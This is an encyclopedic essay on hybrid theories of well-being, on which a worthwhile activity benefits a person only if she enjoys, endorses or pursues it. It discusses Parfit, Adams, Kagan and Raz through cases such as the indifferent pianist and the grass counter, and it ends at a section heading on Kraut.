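# Hybrid theories of well-being: when a worthwhile activity benefits a person only if they enjoy, endorse or care about it

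## What hybrid theories of well-being claim, and why anyone wants one

Hybrid theories of well-being are views in moral philosophy about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. A pianist might play superbly and be admired by critics and audiences, yet neither enjoy playing nor want to do it. She performs because her parents built her childhood around the piano and engagements followed, and if she could no longer play, she would miss only the income. On a hybrid theory, her playing does her no good, or much less good than it would if she cared about it. Caring isn't enough on its own, because what she cares about must also be worth caring about.

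The question concerns well-being, which in ordinary speech mostly means health. Philosophers use the word more broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, it covers whatever is good for a person in itself, apart from what it leads to. The pianist's fee is good for her only because of what it buys. The important words are "good for". The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, and it is still an open question whether it is good for the giver. The pianist's playing is admirable in the same way, and perhaps generous too, and neither fact tells us whether she is any better off for it. (The negative side of well-being is ill-being: agony is bad in itself for the person who suffers it, which is more than the absence of something good.)

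A subjective theory explains what benefits a person by that person's own attitudes or feelings. The simplest example is the desire theory, on which getting what you want is good for you because you want it. Philosophers usually also classify hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for anyone, as subjective. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, points out that hedonism is subjective in the strict sense only if pleasures are, by definition, the sensations we want to have for how they feel. If pleasure is instead good for you whatever your attitude to it, your attitude doesn't explain the benefit. On either theory, playing as such does nothing for the pianist, because it gives her no pleasure and satisfies no desire of hers except the desire to be paid.

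On an objective theory, some things benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The usual candidates include knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty. Playing at the pianist's level is an achievement by almost anyone's standard, so an objective theorist who counts achievement as a good has to say that it benefits her, no matter how little it moves her.

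Her case challenges perfectionism more sharply than any other objective theory. Perfectionists hold that things are good for us because they develop or perfect the capacities that belong to human nature. The view descends from Aristotle, who placed the human good in exercising reason well, and Hurka defended a modern version in 1993. The pianist has trained her memory, her hearing and the control of her hands about as far as a human being can, and her indifference does not make these capacities any less developed. A perfectionist could answer that feeling is a human capacity too, and that she is not exercising hers. That would explain why her life lacks something, but not why the playing itself should be any less good for her.

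### Worthless pursuits

People can want things that seem to do nothing for them. This is a reason not to simply side with the subjective theories, which say that the playing is no good to her.

Woodard explains in *Hybrid Theories*, a survey chapter on these views, that this complaint needs some care. The hard cases for a desire theory are desires whose satisfaction seems to add nothing at all to a person's well-being. Wicked desires are irrelevant, since the topic is well-being and not morality. Reckless desires are no great problem either. If someone longs to ride a motorcycle at high speed while drunk, a desire theorist can say that the ride is good for him as far as it goes, but that the likely injury will stop him satisfying many other desires.

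In 1994, Richard Kraut described a man who wants to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. The man spends his winters doing this, and hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to reach the icicles on tall buildings. Kraut thinks that satisfying this desire does the man no good. Woodard adds that the man gets no pleasure from any of it, so that only the satisfied desire could benefit him.

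A desire theorist can count only informed desires, meaning those that would survive full information and the correction of mistakes. But the icicle fanatic doesn't seem to be making a mistake. Nor does the grass counter, a character John Rawls made famous in 1971. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, even though she knows all about the options open to her. Woodard also reports a suspicion that informed desires could matter more than uninformed ones only if some things are more worth wanting than others. A theorist who accepts this has already brought in objective value.

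None of this refutes a determined subjectivist. Some people, once assured that the mathematician is well informed and free of neurosis, accept that counting grass is the best life for her, and it is hard to argue with them further. But the complaint rests on a little more than a clash of intuitions. Aristotle thought that desire follows opinion. For example, we want to write a great novel because we think it would be a good thing to do. If desire usually works this way, it would be strange if wanting to write the novel were what made it good for its author.

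Hedonists face a version of the same complaint. Hurka's examples are the pleasures of eating chocolate and rolling in the mud. If pleasure is all that counts, a life containing only pleasures like these could be ideal, provided they were intense enough.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Objective theorists can dismiss the grass counter easily, because they need not put any value on counting grass. Their problem is the pianist.

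Peter Railton gave the classic statement of what philosophers now call the alienation objection in 1986, in a passage that Alwood (2023) quotes in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*. Railton wrote that what is valuable for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, if she were rational and aware. To suppose that it might fail to engage her at all would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

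Fanciullo illustrates it in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* with a woman called Ann. Her job feels tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative and toxic, and her religion only shames and demeans her. It would be absurd to insist that work, family and religion are still good for Ann, but it is less clear that her lack of engagement is the reason. A toxic family is a poor specimen of a family, and an objective theorist can say that it never had the worth that families usually have. The pianist is a better test because her playing is as good as playing gets and only her engagement is missing.

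There is also some doubt about what the objection demands. Alwood finds several different requirements under the one name:

- a good must fit the person
- the person must not be alienated from it
- it must not leave her emotionally cold
- her own judgement must have authority over what is good for her.

Alwood argues that the requirement about authority more or less assumes that objective theories are false. The requirement about alienation is a problem for every theory. Suppose John is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When his everyday desires are satisfied, he sincerely denies that he is any better off. A desire theorist has to say that John has benefited and is estranged from his own good. So subjective theories also allow substantial alienation, and Alwood thinks the version of the alienation requirement worth keeping is the one about feeling.

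Fanciullo reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Many philosophers read Railton as requiring that a person value a thing before it can be good for her (the "resonance constraint"). Infants and cats probably don't value anything in this reflective sense, yet an infant's health and happiness are good for the infant. And someone who spends her life enjoying herself but doesn't value enjoyment seems better off than someone who stares blankly at a wall. Fanciullo therefore requires only some positive feeling in connection with the good. The pianist doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, so her case doesn't depend on which wording of the constraint is right.

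One reply from objective theorists, which Woodard takes from Guy Fletcher, is to list only goods that already contain a positive attitude. Friendship involves some warmth towards the friend and happiness involves feeling happy, so nobody could score highly on such a list while feeling nothing. This answers the crudest form of the objection, but it doesn't work for knowledge, which appears on many lists and requires no positive attitude. Virtuosity at the keyboard seems much more like knowledge than like friendship. Woodard adds that a person might be happy and still not care about being happy.

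The blunter reply is that an élitist theory can still be true. Perhaps playing is good for the pianist even though, sadly, she can't feel it. Nothing follows directly about what anyone may do to her, since a person could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose forcing it on anybody.

### Two conditions for one benefit

Someone who feels the force of both complaints can keep switching theories, moving to an objective one because of the grass counter and back to a subjective one because of the pianist. Over the past few decades, several philosophers have proposed to resolve this by requiring both engagement and objective goodness. Woodard calls the claim their proposals share the joint necessity model. It holds that a thing is part of a person's well-being if, and only if, she engages with it and it is objectively good, and that it is part of her well-being because both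 conditions are met.

"Engages" can mean enjoying, wanting, endorsing or committed pursuit, depending on the theory. Worth is the value the thing has independently of her attitude. The "only if" rules out a benefit from the cold pianist's playing, which has worth without engagement, and from the grass counter's project, which has engagement without worth. The "if" means that nothing further is needed, so a pianist who plays equally well and loves it gets the full benefit. The "because" means that engagement and worth must explain the benefit, not just be present whenever there is one.

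That last point rests on a distinction between what well-being consists of and what explains why it consists of that. Woodard uses "constituent" for anything that is itself a part of someone's well-being, and "factor" for anything that helps to explain why a constituent is one. Similarly, a football score consists of goals. A goal counts because the ball crossed the line and nobody was offside, but those facts are not themselves parts of the score.

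With the distinction in hand it is easier to see how a hybrid theory differs from a pluralist view, which can look like the same thing. A pluralist thinks there is more than one kind of constituent. Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, describes such a view, on which a life goes better the more it contains of pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. These are separate benefits, and a person can have one without the others. A joint-necessity theorist typically thinks there is only one kind of constituent, such as enjoying something good, with two factors behind it. (Some holders of these views do count the enjoyment and the good thing as two constituents, each of which needs the other, so the contrast in numbers is not perfect.)

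A pluralist holds that the cold pianist benefits from her achievement but misses out on pleasure, and that the grass counter benefits from her pleasure if she enjoys counting. On the joint-necessity view, neither woman benefits from what she does. The icicle fanatic doesn't help to decide between the two views, at least in Woodard's version, where he gets no pleasure, because a pluralist of Hooker's kind finds no benefit in his winters either. His case is a problem for desire theories. Anyone who wants a hybrid theory rather than a pluralist one has to rely on the pianist's case, or on cases of people who take great pleasure in worthless things.

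Pluralists can already say that a life with only pleasure, or only achievement, lacks something of value. Hurka doubts whether this is enough. If the values simply add up, then intense enough mindless pleasures could make up for the absence of everything else, and impressive enough knowledge could make up for a life without any joy. A pluralist can reduce the problem by giving more weight to whichever good a life is short of, though Hurka concedes that with vast enough quantities the objectionable lives could still count as ideal.

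Woodard doesn't think a hybrid theorist has to accept joint necessity. He prefers a looser definition, on which engagement and worth together explain a benefit, and how much one of them contributes depends on the other. This allows for a theory on which virtuosity does the pianist a little good even if she feels nothing for it, and a great deal of good once she loves it. G. E. Moore called a whole like this, whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts have alone, an organic unity.

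Philosophers who accept the general idea still disagree about a good deal:

- Which attitude matters? Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan require enjoyment. For Joseph Raz it is the successful pursuit of one's goals, and for Kraut, in his 1994 paper, it is love.
- How must the attitude be connected to its object? Perhaps the good thing has to cause the enjoyment, and perhaps the two have to occur at around the same time.
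- Is engagement without worth, or worth without engagement, good for nothing, or only good for less? And if both come in degrees, by what rule do they combine?
- How much of well-being does the theory cover? Raz and Stephen Darwall claim only to describe the major part of it. Susan Wolf's subject is meaning, which she treats as one element of a good life among others.
- Does it matter where the engagement came from, if other people taught it or induced it?
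- Does the account extend to ill-being, and to children and animals?
- Is the "subjective" ingredient really subjective? Hurka argues that what counts is whether an attitude fits its object, and that this is an objective matter.

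## Enjoying what is good: Parfit, Adams and Kagan

Parfit (1984) gave the best-known modern statement of a hybrid theory at the very end of *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. The statement takes up about a page, and Parfit did not commit himself to the theory. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, describes the appendix as a ten-page mini-essay that has taken on a life of its own. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, observes that most philosophers still follow the appendix in dividing theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists.

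Parfit was struck by how deeply people disagreed about these theories. Many philosophers had been convinced hedonists, while many others had been just as sure that hedonism was a gross mistake. He thought some hedonists had reached their view through an argument with a hidden assumption, and that without this assumption both camps could be partly right.

### The subtraction argument

Suppose an objective theorist claims that knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of beauty are good for people. The hedonist asks us to imagine a person who is in these states of mind but doesn't enjoy them or want them to continue. The hedonist thinks the states would not be good for this person, and infers that their value always lies in people enjoying them and wanting them to continue.

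Anyone who thinks that the cold pianist's playing does her no good has already accepted the premise. Parfit's reply is that the conclusion follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Some made-up numbers show why. Say that a woman knows a great deal of astronomy and loves it, and that this is worth 10 to her. Without the enjoyment, we agree, the knowledge would be worth 0. If values simply add, the enjoyment has to account for everything that went missing:

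10 (enjoyed knowledge) = 0 (knowledge alone) + 10 (enjoyment alone)

But enjoyed knowledge may be an organic unity of the kind that Moore described in *Principia Ethica* (1903), in which case some of its value may belong to the combination and to neither part. The values of the knowledge, the enjoyment and the combination could then be 0 + 0 + 10, or 0 + 3 + 7. The hedonist's thought experiment doesn't settle which is right, because it shows only what the knowledge is worth without the enjoyment, not what the enjoyment would be worth without the knowledge. Similarly, a punchline isn't funny without its set-up, but it doesn't follow that the set-up contained all the humour.

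To find out what the enjoyment is worth alone, we keep it and take away the knowledge. The grass counter is an example, if we suppose that she loves counting. Some people judge that her pleasure does her no good at all. Anyone who agrees with them, and also agrees with the hedonist that unenjoyed knowledge does a person no good, can't reach 10 by adding the two values, because both are zero. They have to accept something like an organic unity or deny that the happy astronomer is any better off, which nobody wants to do.

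This makes a stronger case for organic unities than the one in the appendix, where Parfit only asks us to suppose that there are such wholes. A hedonist should resist it by insisting that the grass counter's pleasure is as good for her as any other pleasure of the same strength and length. If he is right, adding up pleasures gives the correct total, and he doesn't need a value that exists only in combinations. Parfit has removed one reason for being a hedonist, but he hasn't shown that hedonism is false. The dispute depends on what we think about pleasure in worthless things, and the pluralist agrees with the hedonist about that.

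Parfit also had a reason to doubt addition that was independent of his reply to the hedonists. Earlier in the appendix, he imagines choosing between fifty years of extremely high quality, full of happiness, achievement and love, and an endless life that is always just barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we merely add up whatever is good for him, the second life must be better once it is long enough, but he doesn't believe it would be. This example concerns adding good days together, whereas the subtraction argument concerns adding the ingredients of a single good, so someone could consistently object to one kind of addition and not the other.

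### The composite that Parfit describes

Parfit writes that once we doubt that the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts, we might claim that what is best for people is a composite of having knowledge, being engaged in rational activity, experiencing mutual love and being aware of beauty, while strongly wanting just these things. On this view, hedonists and objective list theorists each "saw only half of the truth", because each treated something necessary as sufficient. In an endnote, Parfit credits R. B. Edwards's book *Pleasures and Pains* (1979) and says that Plato makes a similar suggestion in the *Philebus*, where Socrates argues that a life mixing pleasure and intelligence is better than a life of either alone.

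Parfit asks which theory we should accept but declines to answer. He presents the composite, which it is convenient to call his theory, only as something we "might" believe or claim. That may be why he left two important details unsettled.

One question is how much each half is worth without the other. Parfit first says that either half alone would have "little or no value", but a few sentences later he says that knowledge, love and the rest have no value if they are entirely devoid of pleasure. He says only that pleasure with *many* other kinds of object has no value, and doesn't say which kinds might be exceptions. Hurka calls a theory radical if it gives the separate halves no value, and moderate if it gives them some. The difference matters for the pianist, because forty years of playing without enjoyment would be worth nothing to her on a radical theory but might add up to something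 significant on a moderate one.

A hybrid theory can also treat pleasure and objective goods differently. Hurka finds in some of Kagan's remarks a lopsided theory on which pleasure has some value on its own but objective goods have none without pleasure. Fanciullo considers a similarly structured view called "objective hedonism". On this view, well-being consists entirely of enjoyable experiences, but how much each one contributes depends partly on the worth of the thing enjoyed. The grass counter therefore benefits slightly from her pleasure, while the cold pianist doesn't benefit at all. Fanciullo prefers a different theory because he doubts that a view on which the object's worth matters is entirely faithful to the hedonist principle that enjoyment is the good.

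Parfit also wavers about which attitude the composite needs. He writes of strongly wanting to have knowledge and the other goods, then of pleasure, and in the last sentence of wanting again. His view of pleasure makes this less careless than it looks. He thinks the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and reading a tragedy have no distinctive quality in common. They are alike in that we want them while we are having them. If that is what pleasure is, then it already involves a kind of wanting, and the choice of word may not seem to matter much.

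But Parfit also retells a case of James Griffin's in which it does matter. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric and confused. He strongly wanted to be thinking clearly, and he was, so if the composite requires wanting, his thinking was good for him. Parfit concedes that calling the torment pleasant would stretch the word. So if the composite requires pleasure, those hours of clear thought did Freud no good unless he managed to enjoy the thinking in spite of the pain. That conclusion is hard to accept, but Adams and Kagan both chose enjoyment.

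### Adams on enjoying the excellent

Robert Merrihew Adams set out his version in the third chapter of *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), a book that builds a general framework for ethics around God. His *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods* (2002) summarizes the chapter's view of well-being as "a life characterized by enjoyment of the excellent".

Adams uses "excellence" to mean the goodness of whatever is worthy of love or admiration, which is different from usefulness. The abstract of the chapter, *Well-being and excellence*, gives as examples the beauty of a sunset or a mathematical proof, the greatness of a novel, the nobility of an unselfish deed, and the quality of an athletic or a philosophical performance. Adams thinks their common feature is that they resemble God.

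A reader who doesn't believe in God can still take the theory of well-being seriously, because Adams separates what the word "good" means from what goodness is. He models this on Hilary Putnam's account of words for natural kinds. People could pick out water and use the word "water" competently long before chemists discovered what water was made of. Adams argues that competent speakers likewise know the role that goodness plays in our lives, for instance that it is an object of love. He proposes that resemblance to God is the property that plays this role, but accepts that his account of meaning is compatible with quite different proposals. So someone could agree that well-being is enjoyment of the excellent and give a different account of what makes a proof or a novel excellent.

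Adams also reverses the order of explanation used by most recent moral philosophers, who tend to start with what is good for people. He starts with excellence and explains well-being in terms of it. Otherwise, the theory could be circular. If well-being is enjoying what is good, and "good" means "good for the person", then we have explained what benefits someone by mentioning what benefits her. Adams avoids this because a great novel is excellent before anyone has gained anything from reading it.

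Many of his examples are things outside the person who enjoys them, and this has an odd consequence for the pianist. The people in the audience are better off because they enjoy her excellent performance, while she gets nothing from it except her fee. This seems to be the right result, since we would naturally say that the concert was good for everyone in the hall but her.

### The Channel swimmer

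People often don't enjoy the things they are proudest of while doing them. Adams addresses this with an example, which Woodard quotes, of a woman who swam the English Channel. Most of her hours in the water may have been unpleasant because she was tired, anxious and cold. Adams is still willing to count the swim as something she enjoys in her life, provided she savours the achievement.

So the enjoyment can come later than the thing enjoyed. A theory that denied this would have trouble explaining how climbing a mountain or writing a doctoral thesis benefits people who enjoy it only afterwards. But it isn't obvious what the swimmer enjoys a week after her swim. It can't just be a pleasant memory, because a swimmer who lost consciousness a mile from France, and later came to believe that she had finished, could have an equally pleasant memory without having achieved anything of the kind.

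Perhaps she enjoys *having swum* the Channel. That is still true of her at home, so on this reading she has the good and enjoys it at the same time. But it will remain true of her for as long as she lives, so a single moment of satisfaction fifty years later would count as enjoying the good while she had it, just as much as delight on the beach would. Woodard admits some discomfort about cases where years or decades separate the good from the enjoyment. He adds that Adams and Kagan both stress how hard such questions are, and that a full theory would have to answer them.

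If savouring counts, the verdict on the pianist could change later in her life. Suppose that at seventy she listens to some of her old recordings and is glad, for the first time, that she could play like that. On Adams's treatment of the swimmer, her career then counts as something she enjoys in her life, although nobody could have known this while she was on stage. This is less strange than it sounds, because Adams's definition describes a *life* characterised by enjoyment of the excellent and need not specify how well off the pianist was on a particular evening in her thirties.

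### Malicious and vain pleasures

Some people enjoy things that are the opposite of excellent, such as a rival's disgrace. The disgrace isn't worthy of love or admiration, so delight in it is not enjoyment of the excellent, and on Adams's definition it doesn't contribute to a person's well-being, however intense it is.

Vain pleasures are harder to classify, because they may accompany something excellent. Suppose two actors have both given superb performances and are enjoying the applause. One takes pleasure in having got the part right. The other enjoys being looked up to, and would be just as happy with applause for a bad performance. The same excellent thing is present in both lives, but if what counts is the object of the enjoyment, only the first actor is enjoying the excellent, because the second is enjoying his own importance.

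A definition of well-being doesn't settle whether a malicious pleasure is positively *bad* for the person who has it. Parfit's list of things that an objective theorist might count as bad for people includes sadistic pleasure and aesthetic pleasure in what is in fact ugly. He is more lenient when he discusses hedonism. If pleasures are experiences that we want to have, he finds it plausible that whatever someone wants to experience is good for him, however bizarre we find his desires, and that there may be few exceptions. A page later he presents the composite view, on which pleasure in many kinds of object has no value. Parfit is describing rival theories, so he isn't contradicting himself, but the two passages together suggest roughly how much a hedonist would have to give up to accept the composite view.

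### Kagan: pleasure in a good and pleasure beside it

Shelly Kagan took up the same idea ten years after Adams. According to *Well-being as enjoying the good* (Kagan, 2009), whose central formula Woodard quotes, a person is well off when there are objective goods in her life and she enjoys having them. Like Adams, Kagan needs a sense of "good" that doesn't already mean "good for her". He has one because he distinguishes how well off a person is from how good her life is.

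The pleasure that hybrid theories require must be pleasure *in* the good thing, not merely pleasure alongside it. Hurka asks us to imagine someone who takes no pleasure in the poetry she is reading but enjoys the chocolate she is eating at the same time. If appreciating poetry is an objective good, she has both that good and pleasure at once. But the chocolate doesn't turn her reading into the special kind of benefit that hybrid theories describe, because she isn't enjoying the poetry.

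Hurka distinguishes two relations between pleasure and the good. A pleasure can have the good as its object, and it can exist together with the good in the same person. A hybrid theory needs both. Someone who enjoys chocolate while holding a book of poems has a pleasure that exists together with the good but doesn't have it as its object. The reverse is also possible, as when someone is overjoyed at winning a prize that in fact went to somebody else. Kagan keeps the two relations apart. Hurka thinks that Parfit only sometimes does, and he disputes Parfit's remark that hedonists saw half of the truth. Hedonists valued pleasures simply for being pleasures. Pleasure in chocolate is as much a pleasure as pleasure in poetry, yet it adds nothing to the composite when the person eating the chocolate happens to be holding a book of poems. So the hedonists had not correctly identified one of the two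 ingredients.

This seems right as a point about Parfit's wording, though it is a little hard on the hedonists. They did notice that something is missing from a life in which a person has every good and feels nothing for any of them. What they got wrong, if the hybrid theorists are right, is which feature of the feeling matters. (Hurka goes on to argue that the feature is whether the attitude fits its object.)

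The requirement also limits what pleasure can be. Fanciullo describes two common accounts. On one, pleasure is a feeling with a positive tone, which a person might have whatever her attitudes. On the other, it is at least partly an attitude towards something. A bare tone, like the warmth of a bath, isn't about anything, so it could accompany the reading of a poem without being pleasure in the poem. If well-being is enjoying the good, then, enjoyment must be at least partly an attitude.

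### What has to cause the enjoyment, and when

A pleasure might have the right object but depend very little on it. Suppose a mathematician finishes a proof, and a colleague who hasn't read it, and who would have praised anything, tells her it is correct. She is overjoyed at having proved the theorem. The proof is in fact correct, so the object of her joy is a real achievement, but she would have been just as happy if the proof had been full of mistakes.

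Kagan requires the pleasure to be "properly connected" to the good. Hurka reports that this includes the good causing the pleasure, which he calls a plausible addition. Woodard adds that Kagan raises the question of what the *right* way of causing it would be, and the mathematician's case shows why this is difficult. Her finished proof helped cause her joy, since without it the colleague would have had nothing to praise, so if any causal route is enough, she is enjoying the good.

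We might ask for more, and say that she enjoys the good only if she would not have had the pleasure without it. That rules out the mathematician, but it also rules out some people who plainly do enjoy something good. Think of a doting father at a school concert. His daughter plays beautifully, and he listens to every note and loves it. He would have been just as delighted if she had played badly. It would be absurd to conclude that he isn't enjoying her playing. So a simple causal test lets in too much, the stricter test leaves out too much, and it is not clear what would lie between them. (Pleasure that comes from a drug or from manipulation raises the same difficulty in a sharper form.)

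A causal requirement also limits when enjoyment can count. The swimmer's pleasure comes after the swim, so the swim can have caused it. But people also enjoy things beforehand. A couple might spend a whole winter looking forward to a holiday that turns out to be everything they hoped for. Since a cause can't come after its effect, the holiday can't have caused their enjoyment that winter. Strictly, they were enjoying their plans, or the thought of the holiday, and whether that did them any good depends on whether plans and thoughts are worth enjoying. Some people will find this acceptable, because the winter would have been just as pleasant if the holiday had later been cancelled. But it means treating looking forward quite differently from looking back.

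### Believing that the thing is good

According to an AI-generated abstract of Kagan's paper, the connection between pleasure and good must also be genuine, which involves believing that the thing enjoyed is good.

This has some merit. A man might love a string quartet that is in fact a masterpiece, yet be convinced that it is sentimental rubbish and listen to it in private with some embarrassment. He has the good and takes pleasure in it, and the music causes the pleasure, but he regards his enjoyment as a weakness. If the point of the theory is that a person should be in touch with what is good about the things in her life, he is only partly in touch with what is good about the quartet, because he enjoys it without recognizing that it is good.

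But the requirement has the same problem with small children as the resonance constraint. A three-year-old absorbed in a story probably has no beliefs about whether stories are objectively good, yet the story still seems to benefit her. Similarly, a philosopher might conclude that nothing is objectively good and still love her friends and her garden. Even if she is wrong, it is hard to believe that she must change her mind before her friendships can benefit her.

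Instead of a belief, the theory could perhaps require only that the person enjoy the thing *for* the features that in fact make it good. The vain actor would still fail this test, but the child would pass because he enjoys how the story unfolds, and the philosopher because she enjoys her friends' kindness and wit. The man with the quartet may pass too, if he is moved by what makes the piece a masterpiece, and that seems acceptable.

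### Why enjoyment and not just desire

The Freud example gives us a reason to require wanting rather than enjoyment. A slightly altered version of another case Parfit imagined gives us a reason to require enjoyment instead. In the original case, someone injects you with a drug that is addictive but has no other effect you would notice. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Satisfying the desire is neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run short of the drug. Parfit thinks it plausible that having and satisfying all these desires is in no way better for you.

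A hybrid theorist who requires desire can easily answer this, because injections aren't worth wanting. But suppose a man wakes every morning with a craving to translate twenty lines of Homer. He translates them well, and the craving stops until the next day. He feels no pleasure before, during or after. He strongly wants something worthwhile and gets it every day, yet he seems a lot like the pianist. Translating doesn't move him, and the strength of the craving makes it look more like an affliction than a way of caring about Homer.

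The case becomes more awkward if we ask *how much* he benefits. According to the abstract of Kagan's paper, the amount of well-being can vary with how much pleasure the person takes, how valuable the good is, and how fully she possesses it. A theory based on desire would presumably replace the pleasure with the strength of the desire. The translator's craving could be stronger than any desire an ordinary lover of Homer has, and the theory would then imply that he is better off than the ordinary lover of Homer, which can't be right.

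Neither case is decisive. Freud had considered the alternative, and his wish to keep thinking expressed what he cared about, whereas the translator's desire is only a craving. This suggests that the subjective element a hybrid theory needs might be something like endorsement or commitment, rather than pleasure or the mere strength of a desire. A defender of Kagan could reply that commitment without any enjoyment is a rather bleak way of being well off, and that it is better to admire Freud for his choice than to say that it benefited him.

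### Goods outside the person

People can enjoy other people's knowledge and achievements as well as their own. A theory that bases well-being on enjoying what is good therefore needs to specify whether both kinds of enjoyment benefit the person who has them. Hurka notes that Kagan is open to the idea that they do, and even attracted by it. On that view, someone could be better off because she takes pleasure in what another person knows.

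Hurka sets the idea aside for two reasons. It fits poorly with the subject, which is a person's own good. It also conflicts with Kagan's 1994 argument that a person's well-being can depend only on her intrinsic properties, which are roughly how she is apart from her relations to other things. If other people's goods count, two intrinsically identical women could differ in well-being because one's sister really is a great scientist and the other's is a fraud. One could add that the restriction to intrinsic properties is hard to keep even for ordinary goods such as knowledge, since whether someone *knows* that a comet will return, rather than merely believing it, depends partly on the comet.

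Parfit gives a well-known objection to desire theories. He imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If getting what you want is always good for you, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he rightly finds implausible. A theory of enjoying the good avoids this problem, even if it counts goods outside the person, because Parfit never hears of the recovery and so never enjoys it. The theory requires that a person enjoy the good and that the good cause the enjoyment, so distant events can't benefit people whose lives they don't affect.

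The case is less clear if he does hear of the stranger's recovery and is delighted. His delight is pleasant, and the recovery is surely good. On the wider view, he benefits in the same way as a woman who delights in her own discovery. On the narrower view, he gets at most whatever small benefit any pleasure brings. The wider view looks more attractive when the two people are close. A mother who rejoices at her son's recovery seems to have something good in her own life beyond a pleasant feeling. Perhaps Kagan means the phrase "in my life" in his formula to include goods like this and exclude the stranger's recovery, but then we need an account of what makes another person's good part of one's own life.

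### Why some virtue is necessary

According to the same abstract, Kagan holds that at least some virtue is necessary for well-being. A version of this claim, much weaker than the old and doubtful teaching that the wicked are never really happy, follows fairly directly from the rest of the theory if we add an account of virtue that Hurka finds attractive. On this account, it is virtuous to have the right attitudes towards good and bad things. Compassion is a virtue because being pained by someone's pain is the right response to it, and desiring knowledge for its own sake is virtuous because knowledge merits that desire.

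If so, taking pleasure in something good because it is good already shows a little virtue. A person with no virtue would not care about beauty, truth, friendship or anything else that merits caring about. He might own fine paintings and know a great deal, but he would not enjoy the paintings or the knowledge in the required way. Even if nobody punished him, he could not be well off, because he would lack the attitudes that turn good things into benefits.

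The virtue involved is slight, however, and need not stop a person from harming others. A tyrant may love music deeply and know why it deserves to be loved. On this theory, his evenings at the opera are good for him even if he rules cruelly. To reach the traditional conclusion that tyrants are badly off, one would need to add that cruelty is itself bad for the cruel person, and no account of enjoying what is good implies that by itself.

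## Endorsing and pursuing what is worthwhile: Dworkin, Raz, Kraut and Darwall

Freud chose to think in torment, and a theory that requires enjoyment has difficulty explaining how that thinking might have done him good. Joseph Raz, Richard Kraut, Stephen Darwall and Ronald Dworkin can explain it more easily, because they require something closer to commitment or approval than to pleasure. Woodard warns that these views differ a great deal in their details. The differences matter because a person can approve of an activity without being committed to it, and can love an activity that she doesn't approve of.

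### Raz on success in worthwhile goals

Raz set out his account in chapter 12 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists with Parfit's appendix as one of two influential early discussions. He thinks that a person's well-being lies mainly in her success in valuable goals that she has willingly taken up. By "goals" he means "projects, plans, relationships, ambitions, commitments, and the like" (quoted in Woodard), so being somebody's friend is a goal in his sense.

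A goal in this sense differs from a craving because the person has reasons for it. The man who craves his daily lines of Homer translates them because of the craving, not because he sees value in translating. He has a desire but no goal, so Raz can agree, without appealing to pleasure, that satisfying the desire does the man no good.

Goals can also be part of larger goals. A man might coach his daughter's football team as part of being a good father. If the team loses every match, he has failed at the smaller goal but may still have succeeded at the larger one. So we can't judge how well his life is going by counting his successes and failures, since some of them matter only because they are part of a larger goal. Many goals also depend on a society's practices. Raz's example is bird-watching. Anyone with eyes can look at birds, but a person can be a bird-watcher only where people recognise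 something like bird-watching as a pastime.

The most important step in Raz's account is his claim that people pursue their goals because they believe them to be worthwhile. He compares a successful gambler, who spends all his time gambling, with a farmer who looks after his livestock. Both achieve their goals, but Raz thinks the gambler's life is less successful because he took up gambling in the mistaken belief that it was a valuable way to live. Raz judges the gambler by a standard the gambler already accepts, and the gambler would not take pride in his gambling if he discovered his mistake.

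This is a better argument for requiring worth than appealing to the grass counter alone, because it doesn't depend on an outsider's opinion of how people should spend their time. But it doesn't apply to people who gamble despite knowing that it is a waste of time, since they never believed it was valuable. A subjectivist can also reply that the deceived gambler's disappointment on learning the truth wouldn't prove that he was worse off before he learned it.

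Success also has to come through the person's own efforts. Suppose a woman campaigns for ten years to keep a library open, and the council keeps it open only because the buyer of the building goes bankrupt. Her campaign didn't succeed, and Raz thinks she is no better off merely because her goal came true. This makes sense if a goal is normally a goal of *doing* something. A would-be novelist wants to write a good novel, so a ghost-writer couldn't give her what she wants. The requirement also implies that Parfit doesn't benefit from the stranger's recovery, which he wanted but did nothing to bring about. It is less plausible for the many good things that just happen to people, and Hooker objects in *The Elements of Well-Being* that we can benefit from pleasures and achievements we never pursued.

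The cold pianist succeeds through her own efforts at something valuable, but she has never willingly taken up playing. Her goal is to earn a living. Raz (2004) makes this condition more explicit in *The role of well-being*, where he describes well-being as the "wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals". He also argues there that well-being plays a more modest part in practical thought than one might suppose. This fits his account well, because the campaigner cares about the library, and she would hardly be wholehearted about it if she were campaigning for the sake of her own well-being.

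Raz makes an exception for biological needs. Food, sleep and warmth are good for a person even if, like an infant, she has not made them her goals. He treats these needs as part of a person's self-interest, a narrower notion than her well-being. On his view, going hungry or dying early can be against a person's self-interest without reducing her well-being, if it is the means to a valuable goal or a by-product that she accepts. Consider a doctor who stays in a town during an epidemic, saves many patients and dies at thirty-five. Raz can explain why fleeing might not have given the doctor a better life. But most of us would still say that his early death was bad for him and that his choice was literally a sacrifice.

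### Kraut on loving what is worth loving

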